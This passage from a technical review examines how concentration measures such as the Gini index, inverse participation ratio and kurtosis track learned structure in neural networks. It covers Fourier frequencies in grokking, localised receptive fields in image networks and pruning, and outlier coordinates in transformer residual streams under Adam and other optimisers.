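A simplified spectrum shows what this does to the index. Suppose five of 56 frequencies have norm 1 and the other 51 all have a smaller norm ε. Then

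$$G = \frac{5}{5+51\varepsilon} - \frac{5}{56}$$

where the first term is the key frequencies' share of the total norm and the second is their share of the number of frequencies.

| Background norm ε | Power in the five key frequencies | Gini index of the norms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0 |
| 0.4 | 38% | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 71% | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 91% | 0.41 |
| 0.05 | 98% | 0.57 |
| 0.02 | 99.6% | 0.74 |
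| 0 | 100% | 0.91 |

When the key frequencies have 91 per cent of the power, the index is still below half its final value, because the 51 weak background frequencies make up half of the total norm. The index rises mostly because components that already have very little power disappear.

Weight decay removes the non-key frequencies gradually. It multiplies every weight by the same factor, which alone would leave the Gini index unchanged. The index rises only because the gradient maintains the key frequencies while the others shrink. With the learning rate and weight decay that Nanda and colleagues used, the factor is 0.999 per step. A component that the gradient no longer supports would take about 2,100 steps to shrink from 0.4 to 0.05 of the key frequencies' norm, and the index would rise from 0.11 to 0.57 over that time. The cleanup phase was longer than this, at 4,600 steps.

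The same network might therefore appear to become sparse at different times under different scores. Furuta and colleagues use a threshold instead of the Gini index. Their Fourier Frequency Density is the fraction of cosine and sine components whose norm exceeds a set fraction η of the largest:

$$\mathrm{FFD} = \frac{1}{2K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\mathbf{1}\!\left[\frac{\lVert\mu_k\rVert}{\max_i\lVert\mu_i\rVert}>\eta\right]+\mathbf{1}\!\left[\frac{\lVert\nu_k\rVert}{\max_j\lVert\nu_j\rVert}>\eta\right]\right)$$

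Here K is the number of frequencies, μ_k and ν_k are the cosine and sine coefficients at frequency k, each bracket counts 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and η is 0.5. A low density means a sparse spectrum, so the density falls where the Gini index rises. In the simplified spectrum, the density drops from 1 to 0.09 as soon as ε falls below 0.5, when the Gini index is only 0.07, and stays at 0.09 as ε falls further.

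This makes the density better at detecting emerging frequencies but useless for tracking cleanup. It also depends on the largest component. In one of Nanda and colleagues' networks, the waves extracted from the neurons by the output weights had sizes of roughly 90, 325 and 180 at the three key frequencies, so a cut-off at half the maximum would miss the weakest, although it belongs to the circuit. Furuta and colleagues found that the density falls as test accuracy improves on modular addition. For multiplication, the density stayed at 1 when the numbers were in their ordinary order, and they recommend a companion score that measures whether each frequency is mostly cosine or mostly sine.

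A third option is the share of power in the five strongest frequencies. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports this share for three networks that had grokked addition modulo 97. It was 98.5 per cent in a transformer's embedding and about 75 per cent in two networks without attention. If all 48 frequencies had equal power, any five would hold about 10 per cent. If power were spread evenly among the top five and evenly among the rest, the Gini indices of the amplitudes would be about 0.63 for the transformer and 0.27 for the other two. All three networks had learned the task, so even a large difference in either score need not mean a difference in ability. The comparison uses one random seed per network.

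### Evidence that the key frequencies matter

Nanda and colleagues tested the finished network by deleting parts of it.

| Change | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions of neuron activity that feed the key frequencies | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Guessing evenly among 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73, so the network without those ten directions does worse than guessing. Removing any one key frequency from the logits also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other single frequency did not raise it. The small improvements in the second and third rows matter little in practice, since the loss was already close to zero, but they show that what remained outside the key frequencies contributed nothing to the answers.

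Four more networks, trained from different random seeds, showed the same pattern with different frequencies, each using three or four. Removing those frequencies raised the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to between 6.5 and 11, and removing everything else lowered it to about 6 × 10⁻⁸. All five networks finished memorising at around epoch 1,400, but circuit formation and cleanup came at different times in each. The timing of the sharp rise in the Gini index varied with the timing of cleanup. If fitting the training data were enough to cause the rise, it should have come at about the same time in every run.

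*Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026) repeats the calculation at p = 197, using accuracy instead of loss, and again finds that dominant frequencies emerge as the network groks.

However, a network can generalise without high concentration. Nanda and colleagues' dropout networks had Gini indices of 0.26 or less in their embeddings, but still answered at least 99 per cent of unseen questions correctly. Two of them had a test loss below 10⁻⁸, lower than the main network's. Their logits consisted mostly of waves in a + b − c at a few key frequencies, so they had learned the same algorithm without removing the other frequencies from the embedding. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the networks had not trained for long enough, or that dropout forces a network to keep redundant copies.

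Nor does a high index show that a network grokked. When the training set contained 60 per cent of the pairs or more, the networks generalised with no delay, and three of the four listed ended with an embedding index of about 0.8. (The fourth reached 0.62.)

Penalising the sum of the absolute weights instead of using weight decay or dropout prevented grokking in every run. This penalty favours weights with many exact zeros, and by the uncertainty principle such weights must spread over many frequencies. Nanda and colleagues give a similar explanation.

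### A spectral Gini index with controls

In *Grokking as Relational Abstraction Learning in Modular Arithmetic Transformers*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) compute a Gini index in Fourier space for a much larger model. Their main network has 48 layers, and they train it for 100,000 steps on half of all pairs modulo 97. The index rises sharply at about the same time as test accuracy, and in an appendix they check whether something other than learning could explain the rise.

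Zhang and colleagues trained models with weight decays of 0, 0.1 and 1. The Gini index rose sharply in all three cases, reaching higher levels with stronger decay. The rise at zero shows that explicit weight decay is not required. By contrast, Nanda and colleagues' transformers failed to grok without regularisation, though they had less training data and processed all of it at every step.

The rise also appeared for p = 53, 97 and 113, and came later for larger primes. In a separate sweep over nine primes from 29 to 113, the time to grok grew roughly as p to the power 2.2. Zhang and colleagues attributed this to the larger space the network has to search. Much of the growth may simply reflect the batch size, because with 512 examples per step, the number of steps in one pass through the training set grows as p² once the set is larger than a single batch. Nanda and colleagues, who used the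 full training set at every step, saw the opposite trend. At a weight decay of 1, their networks never generalised for p = 53 but generalised immediately for p = 401.

The baselines are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues report that random Gaussian weights have an index near zero and that the trained index is more than three times that of a network with fixed random Fourier features. Their formula takes a two-dimensional transform of the embedding matrix and computes the index over the power of every coefficient. For Gaussian weights, this should give about 0.5, and no trained network could reach three times that value because the index cannot exceed 1. Pooling norms over rows should instead give a baseline near zero. The appendix may use a different version of the score from the main text, so its ratio of three should not be applied to other studies.

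In the strongest check, Zhang and colleagues randomly permuted the entries of the weight matrix at the end of training as a control, and the Gini index fell to the random baseline. They say this "rigorously proves" that the high score comes from the weights aligning with Fourier waves.

The control proves that the sizes of the weights do not explain the high Gini index, since the scrambled matrix has exactly the same entries. But scrambling destroys all structure in the matrix, not only periodic structure. Suppose the entries in each row of an embedding rose in a straight line from the column for 0 to the column for 112. This matrix has no repeating pattern, and it jumps between 112 and 0, where modular addition requires continuity. Its pooled Gini index would still be about 0.54, because most of a ramp's power is at low frequencies, and scrambling would lower it to the baseline too.

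A stricter control applies the same random reordering of the numbers 0 to p − 1 to every row. This destroys only the order of the numbers, and keeps each row's values and all the relations between rows. The baseline is then higher for an embedding made of five frequencies, which occupies ten directions of equal size. Its pooled index would be about 0.09 after this reordering, compared with 0.025 if all entries were scrambled independently. Neither control tests whether the network uses the frequencies, which requires deleting them, as Nanda and colleagues did.

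Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, ran a control of the stricter kind on modular multiplication, using a different score from the Gini index. To compute it, Sivasankar averaged each neuron's activation over all inputs with the same answer, found the neuron's strongest frequency, and measured how many neurons shared the same strongest frequency. Sivasankar applied this score to the same activations with the answers in logarithm order, numerical order and random orders. In 59 of 60 networks, the score in logarithm order was the first to pass 0.5 and stay above it for 500 steps.

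Part of that lead came from the fixed threshold, because untrained networks already scored higher in logarithm order. When Sivasankar instead required the same rise above each order's untrained level, logarithm order still came first in at least 16 of 20 networks for each prime. The score also reflected some of the structure in the wrong orders, since an artificial layer whose neurons agreed perfectly typically scored 0.40 in a random order, compared with 1 in logarithm order.

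### Does a rising Gini index predict grokking?

A score can rise before test accuracy without predicting it. Sivasankar trained 179 networks that grokked, on multiplication and six other group tasks. All of them memorised their training sets first, and memorisation led grokking by more, on average, than the agreement score did. Any quantity that changes while a network fits its training data will also lead grokking, so the lead alone is weak evidence that the score is predictive. Networks whose neurons agreed earlier did not generalise much earlier, with a rank correlation of only 0.18 within tasks. Sivasankar withdrew the claim, made in an earlier version of the paper, that the score was a causal precursor and the earliest available predictor.

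The other test is whether the score stays low in networks that never generalise. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained close copies of Nanda and colleagues' transformer on addition modulo 97 and compared 29 that grokked with seven that did not. The inverse participation ratio of the embedding in the Fourier basis rose before test accuracy reached 95 per cent in nearly every network that grokked. It also rose in all seven that did not, and in five simpler networks trained on random answers.

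These false alarms are partly due to the method. The seven transformers were trained for 25,000 steps, and some might have grokked later. In the simpler networks, the alarm went off as soon as the period used to set its threshold ended, whatever period Mehendale and Chopra chose, so a less sensitive alarm might do better. But concentration also rose in training on random answers, which have no rule to learn however long training lasts, so some concentration comes from training itself. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports a similar problem with a score that needs no choice of basis and measures how evenly the variance of a network's activations is spread over their principal directions. Before grokking, the score fell as alignment with the Fourier basis rose, with an average correlation of −0.82, but it also fell in a network without attention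 that never grokked and had almost no Fourier alignment.

None of this tests the Gini index directly. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on random answers, but reported a different complexity measure for those runs. The index's slow early rise is no better as a warning than that of the inverse participation ratio until someone tracks the index in networks that fail to generalise.

The timing of the later, sharper rise is easier to establish. Mehendale and Chopra measured restricted and excluded loss in their 29 networks, which gives the order of events across many seeds. Restricted loss had fallen halfway about 2,000 steps before test accuracy reached 95 per cent, and excluded loss had risen halfway about 1,000 steps before. The number of embedding directions needed to keep the network's outputs within 10 per cent of their original values fell mainly when accuracy reached 95 per cent and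 continued to fall afterwards. Both that number and the pooled Gini index change when training removes frequencies that the solution does not need.

Concentration increases most while test loss is falling, both in Nanda and colleagues' study and in a study by He and colleagues. The order of events appears to differ mostly because the two studies define the final "cleanup" phase differently. Nanda and colleagues include the steep drop in test loss, whereas He and colleagues start cleanup after the drop and so find that concentration rises well before cleanup. He and colleagues also measure concentration by the average inverse participation ratio per neuron, which responds mainly to strong frequencies and so depends less on the faint background.

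The Gini index therefore follows the formation of the circuit and rises as test loss drops. It does not predict when the drop will come. Nanda and colleagues say the same of their better-timed measures, since they know of no critical value at which a network starts to generalise. The dropout networks show that the link between the index and generalisation depends on how training treats unused weights. If nothing removes the old frequencies, a network can generalise almost perfectly while the index stays low.

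## Localised receptive fields in the pixel basis

In networks trained on images, the weights are often concentrated on a few pixels, rather than at a few frequencies as in networks trained on modular arithmetic. The relevant basis is therefore the pixel basis, which has one coefficient per pixel. In neuroscience, a neuron's receptive field is the part of the input that affects it, and many neurons in the early visual system of mammals respond only to a small patch of the scene. Machine learning researchers use the same term for a neuron's vector of first-layer weights.

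Convolutional networks have small receptive fields by design. Each neuron connects to one patch of the image, and neurons at different positions share the same weights. In a fully connected network, every neuron has a weight for every pixel. It could imitate a convolutional network by setting most of those weights to zero, but ordinary training rarely produces this result. *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* (2020) obtained local weights in fully connected networks by adding a penalty that favours zeros, whereas plain gradient descent did not produce them.

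### A task that produces local weights

Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, found a task on which a fully connected network learns local weights without a penalty. The images are synthetic, with 28 × 28 pixels. Each starts as a field of Gaussian random numbers z in which the correlation between two pixels depends only on the distance between them. The images wrap around at the edges, so no position is special. Every pixel then goes through a saturating function:

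$$x = \frac{\operatorname{erf}(g z/\sqrt{2})}{Z(g)}$$

The function erf rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and Z(g) keeps the variance of each pixel at 1. When the gain g is low, the function is almost a straight line, so the image stays Gaussian and blurry. When the gain is high, most pixels are near one of two values, and the image has light and dark regions with sharp edges.

The network had to distinguish two classes of image that differ in correlation length, the distance over which pixels tend to resemble each other. The correlation length was 2.8 pixels in one class and 5.6 in the other. With 100 hidden neurons and new images at every training step, the network reached over 98 per cent accuracy.

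About half the neurons came to detect the longer correlations, and each of these had large weights only in a small region of the image. These regions were spread across the image, and the weight patterns in them looked much like the filters of a convolutional network trained on the same task. The other half detected the shorter correlations, and their weights became combinations of a few high-frequency waves that cover the whole image.

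Ingrosso and Goldt measured localisation with the inverse participation ratio (IPR) of each neuron's first-layer weight vector. The IPR rose during training for the neurons with localised weights and stayed very small for the rest.

They then trained the same network on Gaussian images with the same covariance as the sharp ones, so each pair of pixels varied together as much as it did in the sharp images. Accuracy was slightly lower. The neurons again split into two groups, but both consisted of waves, and every IPR stayed near zero. Because the covariance was the same in both experiments, it cannot explain the patches.

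However, an IPR near zero in the pixel basis does not show that a vector is a wave. A plane wave over 784 pixels has an IPR of about 0.0019 and a random Gaussian vector about 0.0038, values that would be hard to tell apart on a plot. Computing the IPR in the Fourier basis separates them easily.

### Why covariance alone favours waves

Shifting the whole image does not change the statistics of these images, so the covariance matrix has the same eigenvectors as a shift, which are the waves of the Fourier basis, as in Wang and colleagues' argument for modular addition.

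Ingrosso and Goldt worked out what follows for a single neuron, using an activation function simplified to its linear and cubic terms. For Gaussian images, the neuron's weight at frequency k changes as

$$\frac{dw_k}{dt} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(A_+\lambda_{+,k} + A_-\lambda_{-,k}\right) w_k$$

where λ₊ and λ₋ are the average power of the two classes at that frequency. A₊ and A₋ depend on the current weights but are the same for every frequency. Training stops changing the weights when, at each frequency, either w_k or the bracket is zero. The bracket is zero only where λ₊/λ₋ equals −A₋/A₊. In one dimension, if this ratio falls steadily as frequency rises, a single frequency can meet the condition and all the others must vanish. The result is a wave.

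A compact patch needs many frequencies because of the uncertainty principle. Their phases must also align so that the waves add up in one place and cancel elsewhere. The covariance of images with shift-invariant statistics gives the power at each frequency but not the phases.

The argument assumes a task with no preferred position. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan et al., 2025) measured how strongly each output pixel depends on each input pixel in networks that remove noise from images. The dependence was mostly local, and the best possible linear denoiser, which uses only covariance, had similar locality. This is compatible with the result for classifiers because a denoiser has to reconstruct one particular pixel at a time, which gives the waves a position at which to line up. The paper also measured the sensitivity of the whole network,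 whereas the IPR in the classification experiments describes one neuron's weights.

Constraints on the network can also produce local receptive fields. *Self-Supervised Learning of Local Predictive Directions as a Neural Computation* (2026) obtained local filters that tile the image by combining a non-negativity constraint with the short-range correlations of natural images. Non-Gaussian images are therefore one of several causes.

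### What edges add

At a sharp edge, many waves change sign together. Pairs of pixels do not reveal this, but groups of four do. The fourth-order cumulant ΔT is the average product of four pixels minus the part that their pairwise covariances predict. It is zero for Gaussian images. For other images it adds a term to the growth of the weight at pixel i:

$$c_4 \sum_{a,b,c} \Delta T_{abci}\, w_a w_b w_c$$

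The cumulant is near zero unless all four pixels are close together, so this term depends on the weights near pixel i. It is cubic in those weights, so doubling them multiplies it by eight, while the covariance term only doubles. If the cubic term has the right sign, it widens the gap between a region with slightly larger weights and its surroundings.

In this model, the product of the coefficient c₄ and a pixel's fourth cumulant is positive, as required. The cumulant is 1 − 3 = −2 for a pixel that is always 1 or −1, and c₄ is also negative at the bias that Ingrosso and Goldt gave the neuron.

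When they solved the full equation, the IPR of the neuron's weights increased with the gain, but without the cumulant term it was negligible at every gain. They also decomposed the cumulant into a sum of products of vectors, similar to decomposing a covariance matrix into eigenvectors. The leading vectors were local bumps whose width grew with the correlation length, as did the width of the learned weights.

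A network apparently learns the pairwise statistics first. In a run with eight hidden neurons, a theory that treats the neurons' total inputs as Gaussian predicted the test error accurately until about the time the average IPR of the localised neurons began to rise.

### An equation for one neuron

In *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025) asked which non-Gaussian images produce patches. They kept the task of distinguishing correlation lengths, used one-dimensional images, and reduced the network to a single ReLU neuron without a bias.

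Their theory requires that distant pixels be nearly independent, that the statistics not change under shifts, and that an image be as likely as its negative. They tested it on the images of Ingrosso and Goldt and on images from the Ising model in physics, in which every pixel is 1 or −1 and neighbours influence each other. They also tested it on data with a parameter that sets the kurtosis of the pixel values above or below the Gaussian value of 3.

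Early in training, the weights approximately follow

$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = \frac{\tau}{2}\Big[\varphi(a_i) - (\Sigma_0 w)_i - (\Sigma_1 w)_i\Big], \qquad a_i = \frac{(\Sigma_1 w)_i}{\sqrt{w \cdot \Sigma_1 w}}$$

where w_i is the weight at pixel i, w is the whole weight vector, τ is the learning rate, and Σ₀ and Σ₁ are the covariance matrices of the classes with short and long correlations. Multiplying by Σ₁ replaces each weight with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. The function φ then acts on each entry separately. The subtracted terms limit the overall size of the weights, while φ(a_i) does not change when all the weights double, so it mainly determines their shape.

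Lufkin and colleagues call φ the amplifier. It depends on the distribution of a single pixel's value X:

$$\varphi(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[X \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{X a}{\sqrt{2(1-a^2)}}\right)\right]$$

For Gaussian pixels with variance 1, this equals exactly √(2/π) × a, which is linear in a, but for pixels that are either 1 or −1, it curves upwards.

| Input a | φ, Gaussian pixels | φ, pixels of ±1 | Ratio |
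|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.160 | 0.162 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.399 | 0.436 | 1.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.638 | 0.818 | 1.28 |

With an upward curve, neighbourhoods that already have large weights grow disproportionately fast, and one of them eventually takes over. With a straight line no neighbourhood has this advantage, and the weights settle into a wave. For pixels with variance 1 and kurtosis κ, the first two terms of the expansion are

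$$\varphi(a) \approx \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\left(a - \frac{\kappa-3}{6}\,a^3\right)$$

The curve therefore bends upwards at first if the excess kurtosis, κ − 3, is negative. Lufkin and colleagues predict localised weights if the excess kurtosis of the pixels is sufficiently negative and no localisation if it is sufficiently positive. Pixels of ±1 have an excess kurtosis of −2, the lowest possible value. If the excess kurtosis is close to zero, they make no definite prediction, because φ can bend one way for small a and the other way for large a.

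### How well the prediction holds

The simulations again measured the IPR of the neuron's weights and plotted it against the excess kurtosis of the pixels. With 30 random starts per setting, the IPR was close to 1 when the excess kurtosis was negative and nearly 0 when it was positive, and it hardly varied between starts. The images of Ingrosso and Goldt and the adjustable data gave similar curves, which is good evidence that the kurtosis of the pixels matters more than how the images were made.

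The equation also predicts where the patch will form. In 26 of 28 runs on Ising data, the largest weight was at exactly the predicted pixel, and in the other two it was far away. The predicted patches were broader than the real ones, as expected, because the approximation assumes that no single weight dominates and localisation breaks that assumption.

Elliptical distributions, whose contours of equal probability are ellipses, can be strongly non-Gaussian. The theory also predicts that a neuron trained on them learns a wave. Lufkin and colleagues tested three, and fitted sinusoids matched the learned weights to within 10 per cent. (One of the three sinusoids was almost constant, which counts as a wave of frequency zero.) Non-Gaussian data are therefore not enough to produce a patch.

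Networks with ten hidden neurons mostly behaved the same way. When the output weights were fixed, pixels with an excess kurtosis of −0.93 gave sharply localised weights, while an excess kurtosis of 3.28 gave waves. When the output weights could also change, an excess kurtosis of −1.17 produced a mixture of patches and low-frequency waves. None of the neurons became selective for edge orientation, unlike neurons in the visual cortex and in networks trained on photographs.

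### Pruning networks trained on photographs

Pruning also produced local weights in a network trained on photographs. In *Sifting out the features by pruning*, Pellegrini and Biroli (2021) trained a fully connected network on ImageNet32, a collection of about 1.3 million small colour photographs in 1,000 categories. They used iterative magnitude pruning, which repeatedly trains the network, deletes the smallest 30 per cent of the remaining weights, and resets the others to their values from early in training. Accuracy rose from under 9 per cent to over 12 per cent by the time 99 per cent of the weights had been deleted. In the most connected neurons, the surviving weights formed patches and short lines, often with alternating signs like an edge detector. The patches disappeared when the training set was much smaller.

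Redman, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields*, proposed that pruning works by making neurons' responses less Gaussian. They pruned a network with two hidden layers for ten rounds, which left 2.8 per cent of the weights, or about 87 per neuron in the first layer.

For each neuron, they took the mask, which has a 1 for every surviving weight and a 0 for every deleted one, and counted the pairs of surviving pixels at each displacement. They fitted a two-dimensional Gaussian to these counts and reported its standard deviation as the width of the receptive field. They did not use the IPR of the mask, which would have been useless here because it is 1/87 for any neuron with 87 surviving weights, whether they form a patch or lie scattered over the image.

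As in the synthetic task, edges were necessary for localisation. When Redman and colleagues trained a network on Gaussian images with the mean and covariance of ImageNet32, pruning it left diffuse, much wider masks. They fitted the Gaussian model to only about 100 photographs per category, so the covariance match is approximate.

They also measured the kurtosis of each neuron's preactivation, the weighted sum of its inputs before the activation function. The kurtosis rose almost steadily over the rounds of pruning. Deleting the same number of weights in a single round raised it less and gave wider receptive fields, and deleting weights at random did not raise it significantly. The extra kurtosis from iterative pruning appeared at a lower sparsity than the extra localisation, which fits the proposal that higher kurtosis leads to localisation.

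Redman and colleagues deleted weights one at a time and recorded whether the kurtosis of the neuron's responses moved away from 3, the Gaussian value, or towards it. On average, deleting a weight that was about to be pruned made the responses less Gaussian, while deleting one that survived until later made the responses more Gaussian. For the weights pruned in round eight, deletion began to make the responses less Gaussian only after round seven.

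This is striking because the pruning rule uses only the size of each weight. But the result is an average over large groups of weights, and it shows that kurtosis rises with pruning, not that the rise causes the patches. A more direct test would prune weights by their effect on kurtosis instead of their size and check whether patches still form. Redman and colleagues suggest such an algorithm for future work.

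### Kurtosis of pixels and kurtosis of responses

Redman and colleagues point out an apparent conflict with the theory of Lufkin and colleagues. The theory requires a kurtosis below 3, but the pruned networks had a kurtosis above 3, although the two values describe different things.

| Study | Measure of localisation | Kurtosis measured on |
|---|---|---|
| Ingrosso and Goldt | IPR of first-layer weights | preactivations |
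| Lufkin and colleagues | IPR of first-layer weights | single pixels |
| Redman and colleagues | width of the pruning mask's pair counts | preactivations |

The relevant figure for the theory would be the kurtosis of single pixels in ImageNet32. If a pixel's brightness were spread evenly over its range, its excess kurtosis would be −1.2, so photographs could well meet the theory's condition. But photographs lack the exact symmetries the theory assumes.

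The kurtosis of preactivations does not reliably indicate localisation. One of the elliptical distributions gives preactivations with infinite kurtosis, yet the neuron learns a wave. Kurtosis can also either fall or rise as localised weights form. In the synthetic task of Ingrosso and Goldt, the excess kurtosis fell below zero as the weights localised. Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, tracked three convolutional networks during training on ImageNet photographs and found that kurtosis rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, as edge detectors formed in the first layer.

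The type of image probably explains the difference. A small patch of a two-valued image is usually all light or all dark, so the neuron's input clusters around two values and has low kurtosis. An edge detector applied to a photograph outputs almost nothing over smooth areas and a large value at the occasional edge, so its output has high kurtosis.

### Concentrated weights and compact patches

The IPR does not depend on the order of the coefficients, so it can give an ordinary patch and scattered weights the same score. A two-dimensional Gaussian bump with a standard deviation of 2 pixels, for example, has an IPR of only 0.04, the same as 25 equal weights anywhere in the image. The order hardly matters when the score is near 1, as in the single-neuron simulations, because one pixel then has nearly all the power.

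Physicists who study spreading waves met the same problem. *Delocalization of wave packets in disordered nonlinear chains* (2009) describes the participation number as "insensitive to any spatial correlations" and supplements it with the spatial variance

$$m_2 = \sum_i p_i\,\lvert \mathbf{r}_i - \bar{\mathbf{r}}\rvert^2$$

where p_i is the share of power at position r_i and r̄ is the centre of the power. If a wave breaks into distant fragments, as *Nonlinear Lattice Waves in Random Potentials* (2014) explains, the variance grows while the participation number P stays about the same.

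P and m₂ can be combined into a compactness index, which is P²/m₂ in one dimension. *Nonlinear lattice waves in heterogeneous media* (2014) gives P/m₂ as the two-dimensional version, which suits images. This index is about 6 for a solid square patch of any size. Equal weights over the entire image also give 6, so a high index is evidence of localisation only if the IPR is also high.

A comparison with shuffled pixels avoids that problem. One keeps the neuron's weights, moves them to random positions and recomputes the variance. The average over all shuffles has a simple formula. The variance is half the average squared distance between two pixels drawn in proportion to their power. The two draws give the same pixel with a probability equal to the IPR, and otherwise shuffling makes them a random pair of different pixels. Therefore

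$$\mathbb{E}[m_2^{\text{shuffled}}] = (1-\mathrm{IPR})\,\frac{N}{N-1}\,V$$

where V is the variance for equal weights on all N pixels, or 130.5 for a 28 × 28 image. Dividing the real variance by this average gives about 1 for random weights, exactly 1 for equal weights over the whole image, and close to 0 for a small patch.

| Twenty equal weights in a 28 × 28 image | IPR | Variance | P/m₂ | Variance ÷ shuffled average |
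|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 4 × 5 block | 0.05 | 3.25 | 6.2 | 0.03 |
| A straight line | 0.05 | 33 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Two 2 × 5 blocks, centres 20 pixels apart | 0.05 | 102 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Scattered at random (typical) | 0.05 | 124 | 0.16 | 1 |

The third row shows a weakness of any measure based on the variance, which scores two compact patches almost as badly as scattered pixels. Pellegrini and Biroli found masks of this kind, with matching patches on the left and right of the image. Their counts of pixel pairs, which Redman and colleagues later turned into a width, work better here. Half of all pairs in the two-block example lie within a single block, so the counts still peak at short distances.

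In images that wrap around, a patch that crosses the edge appears as two distant pieces, and its centre falls in the empty space between them. Computing the variance from pairs of pixels, with each distance measured the shorter way round, corrects this. The shuffled average must use the same distances.

To test where the compactness comes from, one can apply the same random rearrangement of pixels to every training image. A fully connected network with independent random initial weights should then learn equivalent weights in the rearranged positions, because its only information about which pixels are neighbours comes from their statistics. The IPRs would not change. The variance would rise to about the shuffled average, then fall again once the analyst put the pixels back in order.

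## Activations and language models

Next-word prediction has no exact solution, so there is no equivalent of Gromov's cosines to use as a basis for a language model's activations. Researchers mostly use the coordinates in which the computer stores the activations. There is also much less evidence than for modular arithmetic. The best-established finding is that a few coordinates grow far larger than the rest, which seems to depend more on the training method than on what the model represents.

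### Two kinds of coordinates

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a vector for each, called the residual stream. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output back to it.

Inside a layer, a nonlinear function such as ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons a preferred set of coordinates. But layers read and write the residual stream only through matrices, so rotating the stream and adjusting the matrices to match leaves the model's outputs unchanged. *ARO* (2026) describes this symmetry for models with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, a quantity that rotation doesn't change.

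If training were equally likely to produce any of these equivalent models, each feature of the text would be spread over all the coordinates. But Tim Dettmers found that certain coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) asked why these outliers line up with the coordinates. A privileged basis is one that the architecture or training singles out.

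### The kurtosis test

Elhage and colleagues trained a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value at some point in a test batch. To avoid choosing a threshold, they computed the kurtosis of each token's 1,280 coordinate values and averaged it over many tokens. When a token's values have mean zero, their kurtosis is 1,280 times their inverse participation ratio (IPR).

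In an arbitrary basis, each feature would point in a random direction, so the kurtosis should be 3, as for other long random vectors. The corresponding IPR is about 0.0023. The model's kurtosis was far higher in most layers, and randomly rotating the same activations lowered it to almost exactly 3.

A kurtosis above 3 is evidence of a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule one out, because features aligned with the coordinates could have Gaussian values.

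Elhage and colleagues then looked for the cause of the heavy tails. Standard layer normalisation depends on the basis because it subtracts the mean of the coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor. They replaced it with a version that does neither, and the tails were, if anything, heavier. To test whether rounding errors were the cause, they rotated the modified model after training, which changed its loss much less than a different random seed would have.

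The most informative experiment trained models with rotations built in. In one model, every layer read the residual stream through the same fixed rotation and wrote back through its inverse. The stream then had a kurtosis of 3, but the heavy tails reappeared in the rotated coordinates where the layers compute. In another model, each read and write had its own rotation, and the heavy tails almost disappeared. Both models predicted text as well as the original. The outliers therefore develop when many layers compute in the same coordinates, and a model can predict text equally well without them.

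### Adam and the coordinates

That left the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Adam, the usual choice, divides each weight's update by a running average of the size of that weight's gradients. Suppose the first gradient for two weights is (3, 1). Plain gradient descent moves them in the ratio 3 to 1, while Adam moves both by the same amount. If we rotate the axes so that the first points along the gradient, Adam steps along the gradient instead, whereas plain gradient descent takes the same step however the axes are rotated.

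Elhage and colleagues tentatively attributed the privileged basis to Adam after ruling out other explanations. Caples and Neuhaus (2024) tested this directly in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer LM residual stream*. They trained a model with 12 million parameters on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent with momentum. The excess kurtosis (the kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 with Adam and stayed at about 0 with gradient descent, which needed roughly 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. They call this conclusive. It is strong evidence for their small model, but they leave open how Adam causes features to line up with the coordinates.

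Experiments on larger models show that Adam is not the only cause. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) compares Adam with SOAP, which applies Adam's rule in rotated coordinates that it updates during training. The paper also varies the architecture. The table gives the average kurtosis across layers for models with 125 million parameters, with the learning rate and other settings held fixed.

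| Architecture | Adam | SOAP |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.4 | 5.1 |
| Gated attention | 28.8 | 16.7 |
| No standard normalisation layers | 12.0 | 1.2 |

SOAP lowered the kurtosis in every row, and removing the normalisation layers lowered it in every column. The models trained with SOAP also predicted text slightly better.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, found the same combination of causes at 1.4 billion parameters. They used Muon, an optimiser that transforms each gradient matrix as a whole instead of rescaling its entries. Perplexity in the table measures prediction error, so lower is better.

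| Training set-up | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 | 11.4 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575.12 | 11.4 |
| Muon throughout | 361.35 | 11.7 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings and two architectural changes | 0.04 | 11.2 |

One architectural change gives all coordinates a single normalisation factor, and the other adds a learned matrix next to the embeddings that spreads out any outliers. Elhage and colleagues had found that a single factor made no difference under Adam. The results are compatible if several parts of the set-up can each single out coordinates, so that the others still do so when one is removed. It is less clear why gradient descent alone was enough for Caples and Neuhaus. Their model was over a hundred times smaller and was trained on much simpler text.

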